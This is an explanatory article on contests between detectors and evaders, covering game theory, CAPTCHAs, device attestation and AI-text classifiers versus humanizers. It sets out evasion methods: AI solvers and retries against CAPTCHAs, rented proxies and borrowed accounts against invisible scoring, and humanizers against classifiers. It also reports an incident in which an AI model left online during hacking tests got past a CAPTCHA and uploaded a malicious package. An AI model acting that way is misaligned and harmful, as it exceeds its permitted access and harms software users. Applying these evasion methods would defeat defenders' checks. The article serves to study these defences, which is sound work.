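# Who adapts last in contests between AI detectors and evaders

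## The game between detector and evader, and three meanings of moving last

A detector is any test that sorts items into two piles, "flag" and "pass". Email providers use detectors to find spam, universities use them to find essays written by a language model, and border agencies use scanners to check luggage. The defender runs the test. The evader is a person, program or AI model that has an item belonging in the "flag" pile and tries to get it passed.

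These contests go in rounds. A defender releases a detector, evaders study it and change what they send, and the defender changes the detector in response. The rounds continue for as long as both sides find them worthwhile. A common view in computer security is that the side that adapts last wins, and that this side is usually the evader. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other does, helps determine when that view is right and separate the several things people mean by "last".

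### Error rates and feedback

The detection rate is the percentage of items that should be flagged that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the percentage of items that should not be flagged that it flags. Neither rate is very informative without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Most detectors give each item a score and flag items that score above a threshold chosen by the defender. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

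A detector with good detection and false positive rates can still lead to many wrong accusations. Suppose a language model wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays that students hand in, and the university's detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the machine-written essays and 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so one in three accused students is innocent.

Detector feedback, meaning what the evader learns by running the detector, matters about as much as the two error rates. He may learn nothing, as when a student submits an essay and never hears about it again. He may get a yes or no, or a numerical score, or he may have a copy of the detector and can study its inner workings. An adaptive evader is one who uses this knowledge to design his attempt around that particular detector.

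### Who is last, and at what

In one sense, the side that moves last is the one that changed its method most recently. If burglars learn to open a popular lock and the manufacturer then redesigns it, the manufacturer has moved last until the burglars learn to open the new one.

A side can move last by seeing the other side's choice before making its own. A driver who uses a phone app to find out where the police have put a checkpoint, and then picks a road, has moved last in this sense, even if the police have used the same kind of checkpoint for decades.

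A side can also be the last to act on a given item. Once a traveller hands over a packed suitcase, only the customs officer can do anything with it.

All three meanings of moving last can apply to the search of a single suitcase. A smuggler who learns which scanner the airport uses before he packs is the last to see. The officer who opens the bag is the last to act on it. If the agency replaced its scanners the night before, it was the last to change its method, and the smuggler's knowledge is out of date.

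Which side adapts last depends largely on speed. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when people try to game a decision rule, the side that updates much faster ends up responding to the other. One of their examples is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to learn which emails get through and send those. If the provider instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers revise their emails once a week, the clicks a spammer gets that week depend almost entirely on the filter as retrained on his new emails, rather than the one he studied. He should therefore look for emails that will still do tolerably well after the filter has adapted to them.

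The fast side does not always benefit from its speed. Zrnic and colleagues cite an observation of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and logged back on at the higher fare. The platform moved last, but the drivers made money because they could predict its response.

### A game with two features

A very small game shows most clearly the value of seeing the other player's choice before choosing. Suppose the items a defender wants to catch have two telltale features, A and B. The defender has time to check only one feature, and the evader can disguise only one.

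| | Evader disguises A | Evader disguises B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks A | item passes | detector flags item |
| Defender checks B | detector flags item | item passes |

If the defender always checks feature A and the evader knows this, the evader disguises A and passes every time. If the defender can see which feature the evader has disguised, the defender checks the other one and the evader never passes. The evader's pass rate is therefore 100% or 0% depending only on who moves last, which is the largest advantage that moving last can give.

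The defender can toss a fair coin before each check to decide which feature to examine. The evader may know the odds, but he has to choose his disguise without knowing how the coin landed, so he passes half the time whichever feature he disguises. A biased coin would be worse for the defender, because if he checks A 70% of the time, the evader can disguise A and pass 70% of the time. The evader can also protect himself with a fair coin. If he has to go first, and the defender will learn his odds but cannot see the disguise itself, tossing a fair coin lets him pass half the time whatever the defender does. If the defender checks A with probability *p* and the evader disguises A with probability *q*, the evader passes with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which equals one half whenever *p* or *q* is one half.

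So with random choice, it no longer matters who goes first, as long as the result of the toss stays secret. Knowing the odds doesn't help the evader, but an evader who learns how the coin landed can again pass every time.

The usual reason for not checking both features is limited resources. MacQueen and Wright (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, worked with scan results from 86 antivirus tools, none of which detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities that the malware in the dataset targeted. Running all 86 would take too much of an organisation's money and computing, and running the same few every day leaves a fixed gap that attackers can find. They proposed choosing each day's set at random from all sets of up to four tools, with odds computed on the assumption that attackers know those odds and respond as well as they can. In a model with payoffs estimated from real vulnerability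 data, this did better than both the fixed sets with the best historical record and a random draw with equal odds.

### What retries do to the odds

In the coin-toss game, the evader has a 50% chance of success on one attempt. If the evader can retry without penalty and the defender tosses a new coin each time, the evader's chance of failing ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so his chance of getting the item through at least once in ten attempts is 99.9%. If the defender tosses only once and keeps the result, the evader needs at most two attempts, and the only feedback he needs is whether the first one worked. He disguises A first, and if that fails, he disguises B.

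The same arithmetic applies to strong detectors. If a detector lets through only 1% of an evader's attempts, he has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500.

But if the defender bars the evader after his first failure, the evader never gets a second attempt, so his chance of getting an item through stays at 50%. An evader who needs ten items in a row to pass then has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

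Two things limit exclusion in practice. First, the defender has to recognise an evader who comes back, and one who can open a new account can again retry without penalty. Second, exclusion can bar innocent people. A user who goes through 100 checks at a false positive rate of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. Often they are not, because a detector may flag the same unusual writer repeatedly and never flag most people. Either way, a rule that bars people after one flag needs a far lower false positive rate than a rule that lets them try again.

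### Commitment and the minimax theorem

In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) fixes its behaviour first, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. In the version relevant here, the leader picks a mixed strategy, meaning a choice made at random with fixed odds. The follower observes the odds and picks a response before chance determines what the leader actually does.

Going first can be an advantage. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a game unrelated to detection. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

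| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1: Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, player 1 should play Up, which gives her more whatever player 2 does. Player 2 foresees this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can instead commit to Down before player 2 chooses, player 2 prefers Right and player 1 gets 2. She does even better by committing to play Up with probability 49% and Down with probability 51%. Right is still slightly better for player 2, and player 1 averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

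Player 1's commitment has to be binding. If she merely announces Down, she has every reason to switch to Up afterwards, and player 2 will expect it. Tossing the coin first and showing player 2 the result would not help her either, because he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and she could never average more than 2. Conitzer gives the simpler example of rock-paper-scissors, where announcing "rock" is foolish but announcing that one will play each option a third of the time does no harm.

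Rock-paper-scissors and the two-feature game are both zero-sum, meaning one side gains whatever the other loses. The mathematician John von Neumann proved the central result for such games, the minimax theorem, in a 1928 paper. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) gives the theorem's original short form as "Max Min = Min Max", for two players who each choose without knowing the other's choice.

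Both sides of that equation are easy to work out in the two-feature game. If the defender goes first and chooses the odds that make the evader's best reply as poor as possible, the evader passes 50% of the time. The evader also passes 50% of the time if it goes first and chooses its odds the same way. Without random choice, the evader would pass 100% of the time when the defender goes first and 0% when the evader does. As Zrnic and colleagues point out, a player in a zero-sum game never does worse by moving last than by moving first. The theorem shows that random choice can eliminate this advantage.

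The order of play is irrelevant if the game is zero-sum, both sides can choose at random, and neither side sees the outcome of the other's draw before acting. Von Neumann also assumed that each side has a finite list of options.

### Where real detectors depart from the theorem

Detection is rarely zero-sum. When a detector flags an honest student's essay, the student and the university both lose and no evader gains. Evaders also lose the effort they spend on disguise, and nobody else gains from it. MacQueen and Wright include both effects in their payoffs. They deduct from the attacker's payoff for using an exploit, whether or not it works, and from the defender's payoff for each set of tools, by an amount based on that set's false positives.

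When the two sides' gains don't sum to zero, the order of moves can matter even if both sides can choose at random and keep their choices secret, and going last is not always an advantage. Conitzer explains that, apart from the effect of how the follower breaks ties, a leader who commits to well-chosen odds never does worse than in simultaneous play and can do better. Zrnic and colleagues found cases where both sides prefer the would-be evaders to go first. In one of their models, applicants can shift the features that a decision-maker sees, up to a limit, and the decision-maker fits a linear prediction to the result. With a limit of two units and the true effect of the features scaled to one, their formulas give the decision-maker a loss from manipulation of 0.40 when it commits first and 0.25 when the applicants do. The applicants' average gain rises from 0.40 to 0.50 when they go first.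 They manipulate less in that case, because heavy manipulation would lead the decision-maker to give the features less weight. With a limit of one unit or less, the order makes no difference.

These two results answer different questions, although they look opposed. Conitzer compares announcing odds with moving simultaneously. Zrnic and colleagues compare going first with going second, for a decision-maker who deploys a single rule without randomising.

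That last restriction is common outside the models too. A trained classifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so there is no random draw to hide. When a defender does randomise, feedback and retries without penalty can undo the benefit, as in the example of the ten coin tosses. There is reason for similar caution in the theory. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), on the kind of mathematics behind randomised security patrols, proves that in a broad class of games, the best odds for a defender to commit to in advance are also right when both sides move at once. But many of its results fail once an attacker can strike several targets, and an evader with a thousand items to send looks more like that attacker than like the one in the two-feature game.

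### Moving second without knowing what changed

In the two-feature game, a defender who moved second won outright because the defender could see the disguise and recognize it. Most detectors examine an item after the evader has finished with it, but this timing alone does not guarantee the same advantage. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) presents a model that shows what else the defender needs.

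In the model, a user is either normal or abnormal and sends a message, and the two types send each possible message with different frequencies. An evader sits between the user and the detector, knows the user's type, and can alter the message. The defender uses a Neyman-Pearson test, which has the highest detection rate of all tests that keep the false positive rate under a chosen ceiling. The test flags a message when it is sufficiently more likely to come from an abnormal user than from a normal one. The evader wants to lower the detection rate but incurs a penalty for distortion, equal to λ (lambda) times a standard measure of how far the altered frequencies depart from the original ones.

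Take first a naive defender, who moves second but does not know that anyone has touched the messages. The evader's best plan is to leave normal users' messages alone. For abnormal users he multiplies the probability of every message that would trigger a flag by *r* = e^(−1/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the detection rate was *D* without him, with him it is

*Dr* / (*Dr* + 1 − *D*).

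An original detection rate of 90% falls to 77% when λ is 1, 55% when λ is 0.5 and about 6% when λ is 0.2. It falls to zero when distortion carries no penalty. The false positive rate does not change, since normal messages arrive unaltered, so a defender who judged the detector by complaints from innocent users would not notice the drop in detection.

Hu and colleagues then consider an evasion-aware defender, who works out what the messages would look like after the evader's best distortion and tests against those altered frequencies. The evader responds by making the two types harder to tell apart, which now includes altering normal users' messages. This defender does worse than one with no evader to face, but better than the naive one. To illustrate this, they used one feature, whether a log-in failed, from 25,193 network connection records in a 1999 intrusion-detection contest. About 97%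 of abnormal users' log-ins failed, compared with 29% of normal users'. The aware detector again did better than the naive one.

A single yes-or-no feature from simulated 1990s traffic is weak evidence about any detector now in use. The model also favors the defender by assuming that he knows the original frequencies exactly and can infer how the evader will act. Even with these advantages, if the evader loses nothing by distorting messages and the defender wants reasonable confidence before flagging, the evader can make the two types of message so alike that the aware detector never flags anything. The defender is protected by what the evader loses through disguise, and knowing how the evader disguises messages adds to that protection but doesn't replace it.

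Repeated observation also helps the defender. In the simulations, when the same user sent 15 messages in a row and distortion was penalised, both detectors moved towards perfect detection, though the naive one improved more slowly. Repeated attempts favour the evader if the defender judges each one separately, but not if the defender can recognise the user and accumulate evidence across attempts, which gives the defender the advantage.

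### Kerckhoffs's principle

To decide how much to assume evaders know, a defender can borrow a long-standing rule from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, as Petitcolas (2023) defines it in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set this out in 1883 in *La Cryptographie Militaire*, as the second of six requirements for a military cipher. The system must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applied to the tables, codebooks and machines, but he explicitly excluded the key. An army has to give such equipment to many people, and any engagement might compromise it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could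 copy. The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced the idea to "the enemy knows the system", and Petitcolas reads it as a general security rule that a system should have few secrets, all easy for its owners to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure.

In the two-feature game, the method is to toss a coin and check one feature. The evader may know the method but not the key, which is how the coin landed. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated content that someone holding a secret key can test for, so it also separates method from key, at least in theory. An ordinary trained classifier fits the principle badly because it has no separate key. If its parameters leak, the defender can replace them only by training another classifier.

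The principle sets the assumption under which defenders should design and test, but does not require them to publish anything. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) supplied the phrase now associated with this assumption in AI security, and asked researchers to test each defence against opponents who adapt to it.

Kerckhoffs also doubted that an army should rely on quick changes. Some officers of his day argued that a weak cipher would do, because an army could always switch keys. He agreed that being able to change keys at will was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that no one should count on being able to use through the accidents of a long campaign.

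## CAPTCHAs: from distorted text to device checks

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test that websites use to distinguish human visitors from programs. The evader runs a program, or bot, that registers accounts, tries stolen passwords or copies pages in bulk. The defender is the website together with the company that supplies the test, such as Google or hCaptcha. The supplier runs the test on its own servers, so it can replace the test at any time and can always be the last to change its method, but this has not been enough to keep bots out.

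### From warped letters to hidden scores

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put the first known CAPTCHA on its form for submitting web addresses. Spam submissions fell by 95%, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, though the figure comes from a CAPTCHA supplier. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University named the test in 2000. Early versions showed distorted letters that people could read but the text-recognition software of the time could not.

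As the software improved, suppliers distorted the letters further, until people had trouble too. In a 2018 study of 1,027 people, the Baymard Institute, which researches website usability, found that text CAPTCHAs had a false positive rate of 8.66% on first attempts, and nearly 30% if capital letters mattered.

Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009 and turned to photographs, asking visitors to pick out traffic lights or buses from a grid. Ng Chong of United Nations University, quoted in Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, describes this as a bet that only people could recognise objects in messy real-world photos. In 2014 Google added version 2 of reCAPTCHA, which shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot", judges visitors by their behaviour and browsing record, and gives the picture puzzle only to those who look suspicious. The bet on photographs had failed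 by 2016, when Sivakorn and two earlier co-authors solved 70.78% of the puzzles at 19 seconds per puzzle (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026, *Robot Visions*).

reCAPTCHA version 3, which Google released in 2018, never shows a puzzle. It gives each visitor a score between 0 (suspicious) and 1 (probably human), and the website chooses the threshold. The internet company Cloudflare followed in 2022 with Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) attribute the move away from puzzles largely to websites losing customers over them, and partly to the recognition that a single puzzle reveals less than a whole visit does. They searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of four common CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. Version 3 made up 67% of those deployments and version 2 made up 25%.

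The newest step is device attestation, in which the maker of a phone or computer vouches for it.

### How well programs solve the puzzles

The best-known result on picture puzzles comes from *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, in which Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) trained a small image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures and sent a bot to Google's demonstration page. The bot eventually got through on every run, which is all that its famous 100% success rate means. The model's first guess about a picture was right 82.4% of the time, and in one set of 100 runs the bot needed 19 puzzles on average before Google let it pass. In the final set-up, with a real user's cookies and browsing history, it needed 2.7. A human volunteer in the same conditions needed 3.5, a difference that could be chance.

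That model could identify 13 kinds of object. Suppliers could easily defeat such a solver by adding a fourteenth kind or a different sort of puzzle. This was the best reason to expect the defender to win by moving last. Teoh, Lin and colleagues tested it in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They built their solver on a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes in both pictures and text, and did not retrain it for each puzzle. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. They then ran it for 30 days inside CAPTCHA farms, businesses that pay people to solve puzzles for bots, where it solved 70.6% of puzzles of kinds that were new to it. Switching puzzles still stops some attempts, but the evader no longer has to build a new solver each time.

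*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) simulates a year of the contest. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted its abstract in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026). The solver combined a fast, specialised recognition model with a slower general one. Each month the CAPTCHA operator altered its pictures to fool the fast model, which could reduce its accuracy to 0%. The alterations did not fool the general model, and the fast model recovered every time by learning from the general model's answers, even when only about 70% of them were right. Zrnic and colleagues' point about speed applies here, since an operator who moves once a month is the slow side. A real operator could also invent a new puzzle, which the simulation did not allow, though Teoh and colleagues' results suggest that this would help less than it used to.

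General AI agents, which operate a web browser by themselves, were slower to master the puzzles than purpose-built solvers. Roundtable, which sells a rival detector, tested three agents on reCAPTCHA version 2 in *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. In 75 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The agents did worst when a single photograph was cut into 16 squares and they had to find every square containing part of an object. None solved more than 2% of these. GPT-5 often reasoned for so long that the test timed out.

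In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which CAPTCHAs agents would meet in ordinary browsing. They collected the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites, sorted them into 18 categories, and weighted each category by how often a simulated visitor encountered it. A small model they trained on artificial puzzles had an average weighted pass rate 9.4% higher than the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specialised training therefore still gave an advantage, at least over general models from 2025.

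Newer models do better. Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 200 saved puzzles of each of reCAPTCHA's two main kinds. It answered 95.5% of the grids of separate pictures exactly right, and 50.5% of the single photographs cut into 16 squares. The second figure is far higher than Roundtable's 2%, though the two are not strictly comparable because Roundtable's came from a live page. The model was still slow, averaging 84 seconds on a cut-up photograph, and a live session expires after about two minutes. In a small live trial, every observed failure was a timeout.

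The main experiment used free models on an ordinary laptop. These were much less accurate than Claude, with exact scores of 58% and 43.5% on the two kinds of puzzle, but they answered in about a second. Across 500 live sessions, some of them on real login pages, the bot passed 92.6%. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds.

### Why the supplier can update and still lose

A supplier that can move last may not do so. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) describes a solver that its makers disclosed to Google in August 2019. They noticed no change that could stop it, and it still worked in March 2020.

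A supplier who does update has to find a puzzle that nearly everyone can do, including people who are elderly, tired or looking at a cracked screen. Plesner told Live Science that a CAPTCHA only a mathematics PhD could solve would not be very useful. As models improve, human eyesight and patience stay roughly the same, so suppliers have fewer and fewer puzzles to choose from. They also have to forgive mistakes, because people disagree about details such as whether a rider counts as part of a motorcycle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb believe this leniency is one reason their bot did better on live pages than one would expect from its exact scores.

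The defender in the two-feature game protected himself by keeping the result of his coin toss secret. A CAPTCHA supplier can also choose puzzles at random, but it must show the visitor the one it chose. The evader therefore always sees the defender's choice before answering, even when the puzzle is new.

The website acts last on each visit, since it decides whether to let the visitor in. But it has to decide while the visitor waits, and the evader learns immediately from the decision whether his answer was good enough. If it wasn't, he asks for another puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb estimate that even a solver with 43.5% accuracy has a 94% chance of succeeding within five independent tries. A website that refused second tries would also turn away every human who failed the first.

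hCaptcha, which sells puzzles to websites, maintains that updating does work. In a February blog post, hCaptcha (2026) stated that it discards or changes a puzzle when programs start solving it more often, and that its puzzles have developed "in lockstep" with AI models. It expects differences between human and machine perception to remain useful for years. It also reported that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% on sites that adopt its top product, but gave no details of how it chose or measured these sites. A drop in attacks is also different from a high detection rate, since attackers may simply have moved to easier targets.

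One incident from September 2026 supports hCaptcha. Anthropic had been testing its Claude Mythos 5 model's hacking ability and had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The model tried to register an account on a public software index that used hCaptcha. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the model had to pick the shape that did not match the others, and that it kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript concern the CAPTCHA, while writing the attack code was easy. Even so, the model eventually uploaded its malicious package.

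The puzzles did worse against commercial solving services. Ousat and colleagues hired seven of these services and tested them on the researchers' own web pages, two of which used hCaptcha's easy and hard settings. They report that the services had a 100% success rate against puzzle-based defences.

### What a solution costs

hCaptcha's drop in attacks and the solving services' perfect score can both be right, because a puzzle that every evader can solve still costs him something. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the original idea as an economic one: a task that is cheap for a person and expensive for software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues took the same view in 2010 in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, a study of the market in paid solving, which included people solving puzzles for others in real time. They proposed judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the market price of a solution with what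 the evader can earn from the thing it protects.

Better puzzles also can't stop bots that rely on paid human solvers. A CAPTCHA tests whether a person solved the puzzle, so when a person solves it for a bot, the website lets the bot in.

The table gives recent prices, from Ousat and colleagues for the commercial services and from Sivakorn and Gottlieb for the rest.

| Way of solving | Cost per 1,000 puzzles |
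|---|---|
| Commercial services (seven compared) | $0.10 to $5 |
| Teoh and colleagues' solver, using GPT-4o | $24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, grid of separate pictures | $150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, photograph cut into 16 squares | $268 |
| Free models on a laptop | a little electricity |

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an evader pays *c*/*p* on average for each success, and will continue as long as a success is worth more than that. With Claude Sonnet 5 and cut-up photographs, *c*/*p* is 0.268/0.505, or about 53 cents, which would deter much spam. With the most expensive commercial service it is about half a cent, which deters only evaders who make almost nothing from each account. The most capable model in the table is also the most expensive to use, so a frontier model's difficulty with CAPTCHAs does little to protect a website whose attackers can hire a specialist.

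CAPTCHAs also make websites harder for people to use. United Nations University cites a 2011 case study in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the website replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible checks. It also cites research on audio CAPTCHAs, the usual alternative for blind users. These took an average of 28.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 for visual ones, and up to half of users gave up on them.

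### Limits by address

Plesner and colleagues' bot met one serious obstacle when all its visits came from the same network address. It passed the first 20 times, but on the 21st visit Google's system kept producing puzzles, and the researchers stopped after about 200. When the address changed between visits, the bot passed all 100 times. The pictures were of the same sort in both cases, so it was Google's record of the address that stopped the bot.

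United Nations University reached a similar conclusion after building a solver and trying it on its own websites in 2026. The tool got past Turnstile on a contact form at the first attempt. On another site, it solved reCAPTCHA's picture grids in a few rounds and on some visits was shown no grid. The university does not say how many attempts it made, so the demonstration gives no success rate. It calls limits on attempts from each address, combined with records of the address's past behaviour, "currently the most effective defense".

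These limits make retries more expensive, because an evader needs another address for each fresh start. But evaders can rent addresses through residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary household connections. hCaptcha describes attacks in which millions of addresses each make only one or a few abusive requests a day. It believes that standard filters miss over 90% of these requests. hCaptcha has a commercial reason to stress the weakness of other defences, but it is right that no limit per address can catch an evader who uses each address once. A stricter limit would mostly affect people in offices and schools who share an address.

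### Scores that the visitor cannot see

Invisible scoring leaves evaders no puzzle to hand to somebody else. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, solving services beat every puzzle but succeeded only 23% of the time, on average, against reCAPTCHA version 3.

For AI agents with their own browsers, passing version 3 depended heavily on having an established Google account and its stored history in the browser. When Ousat and colleagues supplied these, agents that had failed began to pass with the same underlying AI model. The same account worked for different agents and added no measurable cost per attempt. These results come from a handful of test pages, and other websites may set their thresholds differently. Even then, a website that checks visitors without requiring any effort from them has to trust signals that ordinary people already have, and evaders can get those too.

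Imitating human behaviour might be harder than borrowing a person's account. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents running on three leading models of 2025. On picture CAPTCHAs, the agents scored as well as the people but clicked the squares in a different order. The researchers then trained classifiers on how each participant went about a task. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the 13 tasks where agents and people did equally well, the average AUC was 0.88, while classifiers that saw only the final results scored 0.55.

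They also played the evader. On three tasks that could be put into text, the off-the-shelf agents differed from people by 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations on the average behavioural measure. Training a model directly on those measures cut the gap to 0.22. On a task the model had not trained on, the gap was 0.66, still well below that of the off-the-shelf agents. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, which summarises an earlier version of the work, concludes that the method holds up when the AI does not know how the detector will judge it. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the choice of task and measures would have to be the key, and the defender would have to keep changing it. Three of the four researchers work for a company that sells this kind of detection.

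Invisible scoring requires the supplier to know a lot about each visitor. United Nations University lists browsing history, mouse movements and installed fonts among the data that reCAPTCHA collects, and cites a finding by the French data protection authority that Google's service used excessive personal data for purposes other than security. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of version 2, calls the service a "tracking cookie farm" that poses as a security tool. A user study can't establish Google's motives, but an experiment by Plesner and colleagues clearly shows that the service depends on tracking. In that experiment, a real user's browsing data reduced the average number of puzzles from 8.4 to 2.7.

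### From telling to vouching

Puzzles and scores both try to tell people from programs by their behavior or their equipment, while device attestation relies on the device's maker to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its software unmodified. The website receives a cryptographically signed token of this confirmation and checks the signature. Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, does this without identifying the user, and Cloudflare already accepts it in place of a CAPTCHA from Safari users.

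An evader cannot produce a valid signature by imitating human behavior more closely. He needs a genuine device or access to someone else's. If the website or the device maker also limits the number of tokens per device, each new identity costs him as much as a phone, whereas a solved puzzle cost a fraction of a cent. But the token verifies only the device, so an AI agent running on an unmodified phone can pass.

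Attestation gives hardware makers influence over who can use the web easily. United Nations University points out that it excludes Linux users and people with older or custom-built machines, and that it would make Apple and Google the gatekeepers. A website can offer excluded users a puzzle instead, but bots can then request the puzzle too. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found this weakness in reCAPTCHA's current system, where a bot that fails the invisible check gets a picture grid that it can solve. The website must therefore either shut out some honest visitors or let in bots that attestation was supposed to block.

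Proof-of-personhood credentials certify that a user is a real person. The issuer, which might be a government or a private organisation, first checks that the applicant is real and does not already have a credential. In the more private designs, holders can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their names, and two websites cannot discover that they have the same visitor by sharing data. Ordinary identity checks lack these protections. The anonymous web page *Problems* says that photographing an ID card and a face collects more than the website needs to know, and that AI now passes such checks anyway. It adds that phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk to show that each account belongs to a different person.

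Limiting each person to one credential would solve the problem of evaders coming back under new names. A website could recognise a returning credential without knowing whose it was, so a ban would last. Evaders would then have to deceive the issuer or rent other people's credentials, much as they now rent addresses. People without the documents or device that the issuer requires could not get a credential. An honest user banned by mistake could not open another account, so the website would need a good appeals process.

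## AI-text classifiers and the tools that rewrite text to pass them

An AI-text classifier estimates whether a language model wrote a piece of text. Universities, publishers and magazines use these classifiers to check submissions. Evaders submit a model's text as their own, often after running it through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites text so that classifiers take it for human writing. Classifier makers have an easier task than CAPTCHA suppliers in one respect. CAPTCHA suppliers are running out of things that people can do and programs can't, but a classifier can use any statistical difference between human and machine writing, even one that no reader would notice.

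### From OpenAI's classifier to Pangram

OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it flagged 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English test set and 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, a university that received 100 machine-written essays and 900 human-written ones would have flagged 26 of the machine-written essays and 81 of the human-written ones, so about three in four accused students would have been innocent. OpenAI warned that evaders could edit text to get past the classifier. The company could retrain the classifier in response, but said it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term". OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

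Developers still use the method behind OpenAI's discontinued classifier. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model. The topics had to match because a classifier trained on human texts about football and machine texts about cooking would learn to recognise cooking. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes the current version of the method. Developers collect human writing from before 2022, ask a language model to rewrite each piece, and train a classifier to tell the originals from these "synthetic mirrors".

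Pangram, the classifier that appears most often in recent tests, was trained on millions of texts from dozens of fields. To reduce false positives, its developers repeatedly find texts near the boundary between "human" and "AI" and add them to the training data. According to the research group Epoch AI, the competing classifier GPTZero relies on how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies.

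Detector developers can also train on humanized text. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who work for Pangram's maker, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE* and found that many detectors missed their output. They added altered text to their detector's training data, then trained a model specifically to beat the new detector. They report that the detector withstood it.

### Four detectors and 1,992 human passages

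Vendors' comparisons with their competitors deserve some caution. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave Originality.ai, another commercial detector, a false positive rate of 9.24%. A year later, two economists with no stake in any of the companies measured Originality.ai's rate at 0.11%, although they used different texts and probably tested a newer version.

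In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews. They had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage, matched in topic and length. They then ran all the texts through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, an older free detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from its 2019 model GPT-2.

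The table gives the range of results across genres and language models. For the first two columns, Jabarian and Imas used the test passages themselves to choose the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre, which makes every detector look somewhat more accurate than it is.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AI texts missed after humanizing | AI texts missed under a 0.5% cap |
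|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2% | 0–4% | 2–21% | 1–23% |
| GPTZero | 0–2% | 0–7% | 26–77% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 1–51% | 15–95% | over 99% |

The humanizer test ran every AI passage through StealthGPT at its default setting. Pangram still caught at least 95% of the passages in every combination of genre and model, while GPTZero missed more than half in most combinations. StealthGPT did not adjust its rewrites in response to any detector's verdict, so the test provides little evidence about how the detectors would perform against an evader that adapts.

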